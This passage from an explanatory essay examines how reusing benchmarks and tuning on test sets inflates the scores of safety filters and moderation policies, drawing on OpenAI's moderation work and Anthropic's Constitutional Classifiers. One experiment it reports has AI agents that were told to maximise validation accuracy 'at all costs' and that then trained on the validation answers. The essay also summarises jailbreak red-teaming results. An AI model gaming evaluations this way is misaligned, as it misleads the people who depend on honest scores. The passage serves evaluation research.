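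They also found signs of mild overfitting. In the four largest contests, gaps too large to be explained by chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions. With hundreds of thousands of examples, though, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. They concluded that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse.

### When every competitor tunes on the test set

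Most of these participants could not tune on the data that decided the result. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) studied what happens when researchers do. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training starts. The experiment covered two small recognition tasks, including CIFAR-10, and three language tasks. For each of these five benchmarks, the researchers used eight model designs and 30 runs, each with its own random split of the data. In every run, they trained each design with 30 randomly chosen settings, for a total of 36,000 models. They then picked the best setting twice, once by validation score and once by test score.

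Picking by test score inflated the average result for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark. The inflation was under 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and reached its highest value, 2.8 points, on a language task with only 2,767 examples split between training, validation and testing. In 35 of the 40 cases, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

Tuning on the test set changed rankings mainly when only one model was tuned that way. Of the 40 models, 18 overtook a rival when that model alone was tuned on the test set and its rivals on the validation set. When all of them were tuned on the test set, only two overtook a rival, both in near ties, and the top model stayed the same on every benchmark, because a shared bias mostly cancels out. Published comparisons of safety filters may be skewed in the same way, since a developer may have tuned its own filter on the benchmark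 and run the competing ones with their default settings.

Random search is a mild form of tuning, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge. It chooses all 30 settings without using any scores, so a team that revises each draft to fix the last one's failures could overfit more.

A stable ranking helps a safety team choose between drafts, but the decision to release one depends on its absolute score. If the team has promised to catch 90% of dangerous requests, a draft that catches 80% falls short even if it still ranks first.

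### Why reuse often does little harm

One explanation is that competing image classifiers tend to fail on the same images, so a test set that happens to be easy raises all their scores together. Mania and colleagues add that this similarity does not prevent progress, since two models that agree on 85% of images can still differ by as much as 15 points in accuracy. They also expect overfitting to become harder as models improve, because accurate models necessarily agree more.

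Blum and Hardt suggest another possible explanation, that developers respond mainly to clear improvements and so run an informal version of the Ladder. Recht and colleagues thought both kinds of explanation were possible and found little in their data to favour either.

A newer explanation is that successful models can usually be described briefly. A researcher may check a benchmark a thousand times, but the resulting model usually comes down to a few familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a training schedule. In 2021 Arora and Zhang proposed imagining a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. The fewer words it takes to tell the referee how to build the model, the less the model can depend on chance features of the test set.

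The mathematics is the union bound again. Suppose the final model depends on the test set only through a message from a list M, which somebody fixed before seeing the test data. Then at most |M| different models could ever come out of the process. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test score of every one of them is within

√( ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value, where n is the number of test examples. Because this bound counts possible messages instead of possible histories of scores, a thousand looks at the test set cost nothing extra if the result still fits into a short message.

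### Explorer and reproducer agents

It is hard to test this idea on human researchers, who can't forget the scores they have seen. An AI agent can start afresh. Bertran, Roth and Wu used this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, with Claude Opus models in three roles:

1. An explorer writes training code, trains a model, gets its score on a validation set, and tries again, for up to several hundred rounds.
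2. A compressor reads the explorer's logs and describes the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.
3. A reproducer receives this description and the training data. It has no access to the explorer's code, the logs or the validation set, and it may not search for better settings.

If the explorer's success came from chance features of the validation set, the reproducer should fail to match it. The eight tasks included predicting incomes from census data, classifying ImageNet photographs, and training a small language model, an image generator and a reward model that predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The messages were terse, and one 64-token prompt for the language-model task described a custom network design in shorthand such as "12L 768 6h128 rope".

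Bertran and colleagues tested the reproducer at 41 checkpoints, each a point where the explorer had set a new record. With a 32-token prompt, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result at 38 of them, and the count was the same with 64 tokens. All three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The reproducer got the strategy from the prompt, since on the six tasks where it was also tried with an empty prompt, it did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt. In one language-model run, the explorer had made about 30 non-standard choices. The reproducer matched its result with a 16-token description, but performance collapsed with eight tokens.

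The 5% criterion is fairly loose. If an explorer reaches 94% accuracy, a reproducer can fall 4.5 points short and still count as a match. The explorer's results on a separate holdout that it never queried are more direct evidence. They stayed close to its validation results on all eight tasks.

The formal guarantee for these prompts is also weak. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a limit of B, the margin is

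√( ((B + 1)·ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples, the bound is almost 20 points at 95% confidence. The formula treats every 32-token string as equally likely, including nonsense, but the compressor picks from a much smaller set of sensible descriptions. Bertran and colleagues therefore use the token limit as a practical measure of complexity. The bound also applies only to the reproducer's model, so a close match is evidence about the explorer's model but not a guarantee.

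They got stronger guarantees by restricting the explorer's feedback. In a second experiment, it was told only whether each model beat the previous best, one bit per attempt. On all eight tasks it did as well as or slightly better than the explorer given full scores, so the exact scores seem to have helped little. Here the bound does cover the explorer's own models. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, the number of possible histories before the seventh improvement is the number of ways to place six improvements among 49 attempts, about 14 million. With 5,000 examples, the margin is 4.7 points. A sharper inequality for accuracies far from 50% reduced it to at most 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. The actual gaps between validation and holdout were between 0 and 1.9 points.

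By the simpler formula, a policy team with 2,000 prompts would have a margin of 7.4 points under the same limits, and a team with 200 prompts would have a margin of 23.5 points. One-bit feedback may reduce a team's performance only a little, but it can't make up for a very small test set.

### Overfitting on purpose

An explanation for the absence of overfitting is more convincing if it no longer holds when overfitting occurs, so Bertran and colleagues tried to induce overfitting. They told the explorer agents to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs" and gave them the validation examples with labels. For some tasks, they also added wrong labels or shrank the validation set (from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10). The agents soon began training on the validation examples.

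Of 102 checkpoints, 38 were overfitted, meaning the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers then tried to match each checkpoint from a 128-token prompt, and a shortfall of more than 5% counted as a warning. All 38 overfitted checkpoints triggered warnings (100% sensitivity), as did six of the other 64 (91% specificity).

These cases were easy to detect because the explorers had trained on the answers. A policy team is more likely to face inflation of a few points, built up over many small edits. If a true accuracy of 80% is measured as 83%, the relative difference is under 4%, and this test would miss it even if the reproducer worked perfectly.

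The method also assumes that information about the validation set can reach the reproducer only through the short message. This assumption fails if the agent memorised the benchmark during its original training. Bertran and colleagues banned pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet for this reason, but they do not consider the problem fully solved. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some publicly released base models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers from a set of 20 benchmarks. Giving no credit for the leaked items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

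Gaps can also come from noise in the evaluation. On MLE-bench, where AI agents compete in past Kaggle contests, earlier researchers had found that picking the final submission by test score instead of validation score would raise agents' medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. This looked like overfitting to the validation set, although picking by test score would show some advantage anyway, because it is itself a form of tuning on the test set. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) fixed the data splits once, scored every candidate outside the agent's control, and used one hidden set to guide the search and another to choose the winner. Their agent then kept improving, from beating 81.5% of competitors on average after 24 hours to beating 83.1% after 72. They attribute the earlier apparent overfitting to evaluation noise from bugs, badly parsed scores and changing random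 splits, not to memorised data.

A policy team has a similar source of noise if a language model grades the replies and sometimes changes its verdict on the same reply. Some drafts will then look better only because the grader happened to give higher scores on that run. Before paying for new prompts, the team should score the same draft twice and see how much the result changes.

### Many criteria, many winners

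Nearly all this reassuring evidence comes from contests with a single score. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied benchmarks that report several criteria, which users weigh differently. Blum and Hardt's argument depends on records being rare. With several criteria, a submission can be the best for one user and unremarkable for another, so there can be many more records.

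Allouah and Duchi illustrate this with three submissions and two kinds of loss, where lower is better. For a safety filter, the losses could be the share of harmful requests it lets through and the share of harmless requests it blocks:

| Submission | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked | Loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 40% |
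| Third | 90% | 10% | 50% |

With equal weights, the second filter beats the first by 10 points and the third does not set a new record. But a user who cares only about blocked harmless requests will prefer the third, which beats the second by 30 points on that measure. Each filter has been the best for some user by a clear margin, so a leaderboard that serves every user has to report all three results. Each reported result reveals more about the hidden test set.

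The maximum length of such a sequence determines how much data the benchmark needs. With one score between 0 and 1 and a required improvement of 0.1, there can be at most eleven records, including the first. If users may combine d criteria with any weights, the maximum number of records grows exponentially with d. Allouah and Duchi proved that, for k submissions at a fixed accuracy and confidence, the necessary test-set size grows with log k if the number of criteria is fixed. They also proved that once the number of criteria is at least a constant times log k, the size grows with √k, as it does when every adaptive submission must receive an accurate score. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. The √k requirement holds even if the leaderboard shows only an approximate winner and no scores.

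These are worst-case results, so Allouah and Duchi also tried an attack on real data. Using stored results from language models on four benchmarks with five to ten criteria each, they chose two models with complementary strengths and built thousands of random "routers", each of which assigns every question to one of the two models effectively at random. They submitted the routers, combined the promising ones by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack, and tested the combined router on held-out questions.

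The study compared two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the attacker learned only about new records in the overall score. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's result on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. A "false winner" is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

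| Benchmark | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, scalar feedback | Score gap, Pareto (points) | Score gap, scalar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.4 | 4.1 |

Each score gap is the 90th percentile, over 250 trials, of the largest difference between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions. No final router came first on the held-out questions, so every apparent win was false. Reporting only clear improvements helped, but less with Pareto feedback. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of at least half a point cut the false-winner rate to 8.4% with scalar feedback but only to 66.8% with Pareto feedback.

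These were constructed attacks that used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench. Honest developers don't build models by coin flip, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But their results mean that the good record of single-score benchmarks is weak evidence about benchmarks with many scores.

### Scorecards with many hazards

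Safety results usually include many scores, such as separate rates for self-harm, weapons, harassment and other hazards, and a false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the system blocked. Separate scores are useful because an average can hide a serious failure in one category. But policies also tend to have a separate section for each hazard, so a team can combine sections from different versions of a policy.

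Suppose a policy covers ten hazards and the team has 200 prompts for each. The team writes twenty drafts, all with a true accuracy of 80% on every hazard and with independent errors. If it picks the draft with the best overall score on the 2,000 prompts, chance inflates that score by about 1.7 points. If it instead combines the best-scoring section for each hazard into a new policy, and the sections do not affect each other, the inflation triples to 5.3 points because each choice is based on a tenth of the prompts.

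A team can avoid most of this problem and still use detailed scores freely on the development set, where it needs them to find out which rules fail. For the holdout, it should decide in advance how to weigh hazards against false refusals, for example by setting a minimum accuracy for every hazard and a maximum rate of false refusals. The colleague who holds the prompts then reports only whether a draft meets all of these limits. With 50 adaptive drafts and 2,000 prompts in each category, increasing the number of categories from one to eleven widens the margin for every rate only from 9.8 to 10.1 points. Finding 2,000 prompts for every category is harder.

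Allouah and Duchi show that if users only ever compare systems on one criterion at a time, the number of possible records grows in proportion to the number of criteria instead of exponentially. With eleven criteria and a required improvement of 5 points, there can be at most 221 records.

Once the policy is fixed, the team can still publish all eleven rates from a sealed test set at once in the final scorecard. To be 95% sure that every rate is within 5 percentage points of its true value, the team needs 1,218 prompts per category, compared with 738 for a single rate.

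## OpenAI's moderation system: policy writing, synthetic text and live traffic

Policy writers usually revise a draft by reading the examples it got wrong, so a written policy can overfit to its test set just as a trained model can. In August 2023, OpenAI recommended a procedure for writing moderation policies that consists almost entirely of such reading:

1. Policy experts write a guideline, choose a small number of examples, and label them. These examples are the golden set.
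2. GPT-4 reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts look at the disagreements, ask GPT-4 for the reasoning behind its labels, and edit the guideline wherever it was ambiguous.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they are satisfied with the policy.

The finished policy can then serve as a classifier, and a company with a lot of content can train a smaller model on GPT-4's labels. OpenAI reported that the procedure cut policy development from months to hours.

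GPT-4 never sees the experts' answers, but the experts pass on some of their knowledge of those answers each time they edit the policy. After ten rounds, the agreement between GPT-4 and the experts is therefore a development score, measured on the same examples that guided the edits. The only stopping rule is that the experts are satisfied. OpenAI advised users to monitor and validate the output, but its post doesn't mention a test on fresh examples.

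### Clarifying edits and memorizing edits

Suppose a guideline forbids "promoting self-harm". The golden set includes a forum post by a woman who stopped hurting herself two months ago and writes that she still misses it. The experts have labelled the post permitted, but GPT-4 flags it on the grounds that missing self-harm makes it sound attractive.

The experts could clarify the rule: "Promoting means urging others to self-harm, praising it or giving instructions. People may describe their own urges." Or they could add an exception that just copies the details of the example: "Permit posts by people who stopped two months ago and miss it."

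Either edit raises the score on a golden set of 100 posts by one point. But if 3% of the posts the filter will process describe the writer's own urges, and GPT-4 has been flagging all of them, the clarification could raise true accuracy by three points, while the exception would add almost nothing.

Many real edits are harder to classify. For example, the experts might permit descriptions of urges "by people in recovery", which sounds like a general rule, because everyone in the golden set who described an urge happened to be in recovery.

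A team can test a policy edit by writing down in advance which kinds of new posts should get a different verdict. A colleague then generates fifty such posts with varied details, plus fifty near misses, such as posts that describe an urge and invite others to join in. An edit that clarifies the policy should change the verdict on many of the first fifty and leave the near misses flagged, while one that only adds an exception for memorized examples will change hardly any verdicts.

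Chakrabarti and colleagues reworded the policy and compared the labels, which can reveal ambiguous wording but not memorization. Any faithful paraphrase would keep the exception for people who stopped two months ago. Outside data is a better check. On hate speech, their model CoPE reached an F1 of 91% on test data from their own process and 84% on Ethos, a public set of online comments. GPT-4o fell less, from 87% to 84%, and the safety classifier LlamaGuard3 rose from 74% to 83%, so Ethos is not simply a harder test. CoPE's lead on its own test data probably came partly from the fact that the same process produced its training data, although the two test sets also define hate speech differently.

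A golden set can also be too small to test the whole policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues gave several models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, divided into 177 rules. They asked the models to cite the rules behind their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated. The open model Gemma 4 cited only half of the rules. If a golden set had only a few dozen examples, experts could make a mistake in most sections of such a policy without changing the score.

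### How OpenAI tests models that read policies

OpenAI's later policy-reading models, gpt-oss-safeguard, come in a larger and a smaller version. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers three tests of how well they classify content. In an internal test, the model receives several policies at once and succeeds only if its labels match the golden set under every policy. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. These numbers are low partly because the scoring is strict. If there were five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy.

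The other two tests use public data. On the moderation set that OpenAI released with its 2022 research, both versions scored an F1 of 82.9%. On ToxicChat, a set of user queries to an open-source chatbot, they scored 79.3% and 79.9% using a short policy that OpenAI's staff wrote by hand.

All three tests compare models under fixed policies, so a model's benchmark score doesn't show a developer whether a newly revised policy will work on new content. OpenAI's announcement of its ready-made policies for teenage users doesn't show this either. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI called the policies a starting point and gave no test results.

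Scores can change a great deal with the policy. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-safeguard on the same 2022 moderation set under their own policy, which has 14 categories of harm. The larger version's F1 was 61.9%, 21 points below OpenAI's figure, and the smaller version's was 72.0%. After they removed items whose original labels conflicted with their policy, as judged by two other language models, the scores rose to 74.3% and 83.1%. Much of the gap therefore probably came from labels that didn't match the policy, although such filtering may also remove difficult items. Ovalle and colleagues were comparing the models with their own classifier, so they had no particular reason to tune the policy's wording for gpt-oss-safeguard.

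Models also apply some kinds of clarification unreliably. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, used language models to write 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies with about 20 rules each. Each tested model had to name every rule that a conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the complete set right in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. Its success rate fell to 35.3% when the rules had exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the policies also used invented concepts and terms. Experts often clarify a policy by adding exceptions and conditions, so even a well-written edit may fail on new content because the model applies it unreliably.

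### A guarantee based on the policy's length

The bound for short descriptions in the previous section also applies to policies, since only so many texts of a given length exist. For a limit of 500 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 300 labelled examples, the margin at 95% confidence is

√( (501 × ln 100,000 + ln 40) / 600 ) = 3.1,

or 310 percentage points. Accuracy can't be wrong by more than 100 points, so this guarantees nothing. The margin drops below 100 points at about 2,900 examples, and a margin of 10 points requires about 289,000.

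*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) tightens such bounds by using a language model's probabilities, which give natural sentences more weight than gibberish. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried this approach in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, using 150 to 300 comments from Ethos. An automatic optimizer rewrote a hate-speech prompt over 200 steps, targeting either accuracy or the bound itself.

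When the optimizer targeted accuracy, it produced a 30-word question that listed race, religion and other characteristics, with an error rate of 8.7% on training examples and 14.1% on test examples. When it targeted the bound, the question with the best guarantee was "Is this hate speech?", with error rates of 13.1% on training examples and 11.2% on test examples. The longer prompt did better than the short one in training but worse on the test, as one would expect from adaptive overfitting. But the confidence intervals of the test results overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that the short prompt is better.

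The guarantee was weak even for the short prompt, with an error rate of at most 46.8% at 90% confidence. The bound for the longer prompt was 163%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%. A 500-token policy would also have no useful guarantee with 300 examples. If its text were about as predictable as the longer prompt, at roughly two units of negative log-probability per token, the margin would be 129 percentage points.

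None of this is evidence that a 500-token policy has overfitted, because the length bound gives the same 310 points for a policy that the experts finished before seeing any of the examples. In that case, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 7.8 points for the same text and the same 300 examples. A team that has already revised its policy can get this smaller margin by freezing the text and labelling 300 new examples.

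### Drafting a policy from web pages

Another way to avoid memorizing a golden set is to write the policy without one. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Deep Policy Research, a system that starts from a one-sentence definition of a type of harm. In each of three rounds, a language model writes search queries to fill gaps in the draft, turns the resulting web pages into rules, discards or merges the weaker ones, and sorts the rest into sections.

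Wu and colleagues tested the policies on five categories of OpenAI's 2022 moderation set. They reserved five examples per category for validation and used the rest for testing. Two small models labelled the texts, and only the guidance they received varied:

| Guidance | Average F1, Llama 3.1 8B | Average F1, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Six labelled examples | 0.707 | 0.741 |
| One-sentence definition | 0.752 | 0.810 |
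| Policy from OpenAI's general research agent | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| Policy from Deep Policy Research | 0.792 | 0.831 |

With five validation examples, one mistake changes accuracy by 20 points, so nobody could have tuned a policy very finely on them. Wu and colleagues also justified stopping after three rounds by the falling number of new rules, not by test accuracy. Adaptive overfitting is therefore unlikely to explain the modest gains of 4.0 and 2.1 points over the one-sentence definition.

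The few labelled examples did worse than the definition alone, but this may depend on the model and the examples. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on random Bluesky posts with the full written policy and 0.59 with ten typical examples per label.

Rules from the web can be bad even when they don't reproduce test examples. Deep Policy Research turned a student newspaper's article on sex offenders into a rule that messages with sexual content often contain fewer words such as "I" and "me". Another rule treats idioms like "kill two birds with one stone" as a feature of violent messages, so a filter that followed it could flag a lot of ordinary conversation.

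Wu and colleagues also tested the system on advertisements from Taboola, an advertising company where some of them work. They replaced or removed one section of its expert-written policy at a time. Averaged over four sections, with one response per advertisement, F1 was 0.85 with the experts' text, 0.75 with the system's text and 0.68 with the section missing. The largest gap between the experts' text and the system's was on financial claims (0.83 against 0.60), because those rules depend on the company's own compliance language. The experts' text had an advantage because the task was to predict whether an advertisement complied with Taboola's policy, and that text contained the rules that defined the correct answers.

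### Synthetic text in the 2022 classifier

In 2022, OpenAI's moderation system was a conventional classifier, so Markov and colleagues had to teach it the rules through labelled examples. Models that read the policy itself have since partly replaced this approach, but the work is still useful because they measured the effect of synthetic training data on live traffic.

OpenAI solved its cold-start problem with synthetic text. It used passages that GPT-3 wrote from templates as a first training set for categories such as self-harm, and also to train its human labellers. For categories that remained rare, it also helped to prompt a language model with known violations to generate more examples, which people then labelled and inspected.

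Markov and colleagues used another kind of synthetic text to correct a bias. An early version of the classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. They wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the slot either with a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as "black blanket", which made it harmless. The classifier then had to learn that neither the group nor the insult was enough by itself. With 69,000 curated synthetic examples, average precision on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is a perfect score. Average precision summarizes what share of a classifier's flags are correct across all possible thresholds.

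Adding a larger set of unchecked synthetic text made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as their labelled training set contained and took each label from the prompt. An example counted as hateful if the prompt had requested hateful text, whatever the model wrote. They suspect that the wrong labels this produced confused a classifier that already had plenty of good data. A policy team that labels its test prompts this way risks a similar problem, because it will edit the policy to match wrong labels.

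The classifier also overfitted to particular phrases. The words "all immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, of which 17 were hateful, and the classifier tended to flag the phrase by itself. It also gave high hate scores to text with a "#", probably because some academic datasets consisted of short tweets, many of them hateful.

To find such phrases, Markov and colleagues deleted pieces of each text while the classifier's score stayed above 0.8. The average text shrank from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. The rest included stray punctuation, long passages that the classifier seemed to have memorized, and fragments of misspelled words. People who attacked the classifier by hand found further problems that the test data had not revealed, including the one with "#". The researchers patched these weaknesses with more synthetic examples and a different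 mix of training data.

### What live traffic added

Markov and colleagues trained one version of the classifier on about 90,000 public examples, a second with the 69,000 synthetic examples added, and a third with another 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's own traffic. They tested all three on live traffic. The table gives average precision over three training runs:

| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus labelled traffic |
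|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hateful content | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |

The synthetic examples helped in seven of the eight categories, but labelled traffic helped more in all except the last. The likely cause is distribution shift. The public texts were mostly short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, whereas people sent OpenAI's models much longer texts, many of which contained several worked examples for the model to imitate. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since there were more synthetic examples.

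For self-harm, the synthetic data added 2 points and the live traffic added 54. This comparison is somewhat unfair to synthetic data, because much of the synthetic data here targeted bias in hate detection. The self-harm scores may also be very noisy, because only about five of the roughly 5,500 validation texts would have concerned self-harm if the set was a random sample. No version combined public data and traffic without the synthetic examples, so the experiment can't show whether those examples still helped once the traffic was added.

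Real messages were useful even without labels. Markov and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled texts from live traffic to discourage the classifier from relying on features that distinguish public data from traffic. For the version trained only on public data, this raised average precision on self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281, a much larger gain than the synthetic examples had produced. Once the training set included labelled traffic, the technique added only about one point.

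The researchers used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose the next training examples, to find rare violations worth labelling. The classifier scored 500,000 texts from live traffic, and the researchers picked about 2,000 of them, some at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They did this three times. About 40% of the chosen texts violated at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen purely at random. For self-harm, the rates were 1.85% and 0.09%, or roughly 111 and 5 examples among 6,000 texts.

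The random part of the selection is still needed to measure how the classifier will perform in use and to find violations that it labels harmless with high confidence.

### Rare violations and false alarms

Prevalence is the share of all inputs that belong to a given category. If a filter detects a share d of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless inputs, then at prevalence p its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

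precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

Take a filter that detects 95% of violations and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. On a test set with equal numbers of violations and harmless prompts, its precision is 99%. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. At that rate, false alarms far outnumber correct flags, as in the earlier example of a filter for risky messages, and precision falls to 3.7%. The filter is the same in every row of this table:

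| Data | Violations | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 50% | 99.0% | 97% |
| OpenAI's public moderation set from 2022 | 31% | 97.7% | 96% |
| Random Bluesky posts | 2.7% | 72.5% | 82% |
| Self-harm among sampled prompts | 0.04% | 3.7% | 7% |
| Threatening hate among sampled prompts | 0.017% | 1.6% | 3% |

A benchmark F1 score is a poor guide to the number of false alarms in use unless violating content is about as common in the benchmark as in real traffic.

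Majumdar and colleagues' results combine this effect with a difference in how hard the posts were to judge. GPT-5.6 had a precision of 0.87 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 83.7% of which were unsafe, and 0.31 on random posts, 2.7% of which were unsafe. By the formula above, its false-alarm rate was between 3% and 4% on random posts but about 75% on the moderated ones, so the harmless posts that Bluesky had flagged were much harder to judge. If its detection and false-alarm rates had been the same on the moderated posts as on the random ones, its precision on the moderated posts would have been about 0.99. The change in prevalence alone would therefore have lowered precision from about 0.99 to 0.31, a larger drop than the observed one from 0.87.

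This matters for two-stage systems. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI runs a small, fast classifier to catch as many relevant messages as possible, and Safety Reasoner then reviews the messages the classifier selects. If both stages had the rates in the example and made independent errors, the second would raise precision from 3.7% to 78% and reduce overall detection only to 90%. But harmless messages that the first stage wrongly flags are likely to be difficult for the second too. If the second stage wrongly flagged 20% of them, precision would rise to only 15%.

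If a single filter detects 95% of harmful messages and their prevalence is 0.04%, its false-alarm rate must be about 0.038%, or one in 2,600 harmless messages, for half of its flags to be correct. A development set with 100 harmless prompts is too small to distinguish that rate from 1%, since a filter with a 1% rate would have a 37% chance of raising no false alarms. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.038%, a team would need to test about 7,900 harmless messages without a single false alarm.

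A generator could quickly write 7,900 harmless messages, but they would probably lack many of the odd phrases and formats that cause false alarms in real use. Ovalle and colleagues therefore advise users of their classifier to set its threshold on a labelled sample of their own conversations. Before a launch, a team may have to take that sample from conversations with an earlier model. Almost any random sample of real messages is adequate for estimating the false-alarm rate, because nearly all of them are harmless. Estimating the detection rate is harder, since a random sample of 7,900 real messages would contain only about three on self-harm.

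## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: one document behind training and test data

OpenAI's 2022 classifier improved most when its developers added labelled traffic to the synthetic training text. Anthropic relied far more heavily on synthetic text for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) trained the classifiers on examples that a language model wrote from a list of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. If the list omits a kind of harmful request, the training data will probably omit it too. Any test written from the same list will probably have the same gap, so the omission won't lower the classifier's score.

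The classifiers mainly defend against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues worried most about universal jailbreaks, where one strategy works on nearly every question in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps and someone without expertise would need reliable help with most of them.

### From a list of rules to two classifiers

The constitution for chemical weapons has a harmful part, about obtaining, making and using tightly controlled chemicals, and a harmless part, with dozens of permitted subjects such as cooking chemistry and school laboratory work. The harmless part also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier should block only chemical-weapons content. The rest of the pipeline is largely automatic:

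1. A language model without safety training writes prompts for the categories in both parts.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies, and a filter removes any refusals.
3. Further programs multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The developers add a pool of ordinary harmless text and train two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other scores the reply while the model is writing it, and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold.

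Sharma and colleagues advise developers to update the constitution regularly in response to weaknesses found in evaluations. The evaluations therefore influence the rules that developers use to generate the next round of training data.

### Which tests share the constitution

None of the main tests simply scored the classifiers on fresh prompts written from the constitution, but several had some connection to it or to the tuning:

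| Test | Source of the prompts | Connection to the constitution or tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks | Ten fixed questions, altered automatically | Constitution used in grading; thresholds tuned on attacks |
| Human red-teaming | People attacking a fixed set of questions | Similar grading method |
| WildChat and OR-Bench | Public chatbot logs; a public test of false refusals | Used to set thresholds |
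| Claude.ai sample | Real users | None reported |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU and GPQA | Public exam-style benchmarks | None reported |

Grading also depended on the constitution. To decide whether a reply was harmful, a language model compared it with a rubric, a checklist of details that an unrestricted model tends to give. The prompt for writing this rubric contained the constitution, with instructions to include details on the harmful topics and avoid details on the harmless ones. If the constitution wrongly listed a dangerous subject as harmless, the classifier would learn to allow it and the rubric might give no points for it. There is no sign that this happened, but these tests could easily have missed it.

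### Synthetic attacks

For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues combined published jailbreaks, attacks from their own earlier testing and automatic changes to the text. They held out 5,681 attempts that used only methods absent from the training pipeline. Of these, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and fewer than 5% succeeded with them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the work, reports a 4.4% success rate with classifiers and gives the size of the test as 10,000 synthetic prompts.

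The team chose the two classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of its synthetic attacks as possible within fixed limits on false refusals. Tuning only two thresholds allows little adaptive overfitting. Even if the team had compared 10,000 pairs of thresholds, the union bound would give a margin of only 3.4 percentage points for 5,681 independent attempts.

But the attempts were not independent, because they all targeted the same ten questions. In the human red-teaming of an earlier prototype, the easiest question had more than 30 successful reports and the hardest had four. A different set of ten questions could therefore produce a noticeably different average, however many variations of each the team generated.

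The held-out methods were also new only to the input classifier. The output classifier, which reads the model's replies, did better on the held-out set than on the familiar one. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar attacks often damaged those replies, making them look more suspicious.

### Human red-teaming

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending a combined total of an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's, though nine contained answers to more than six at that level.

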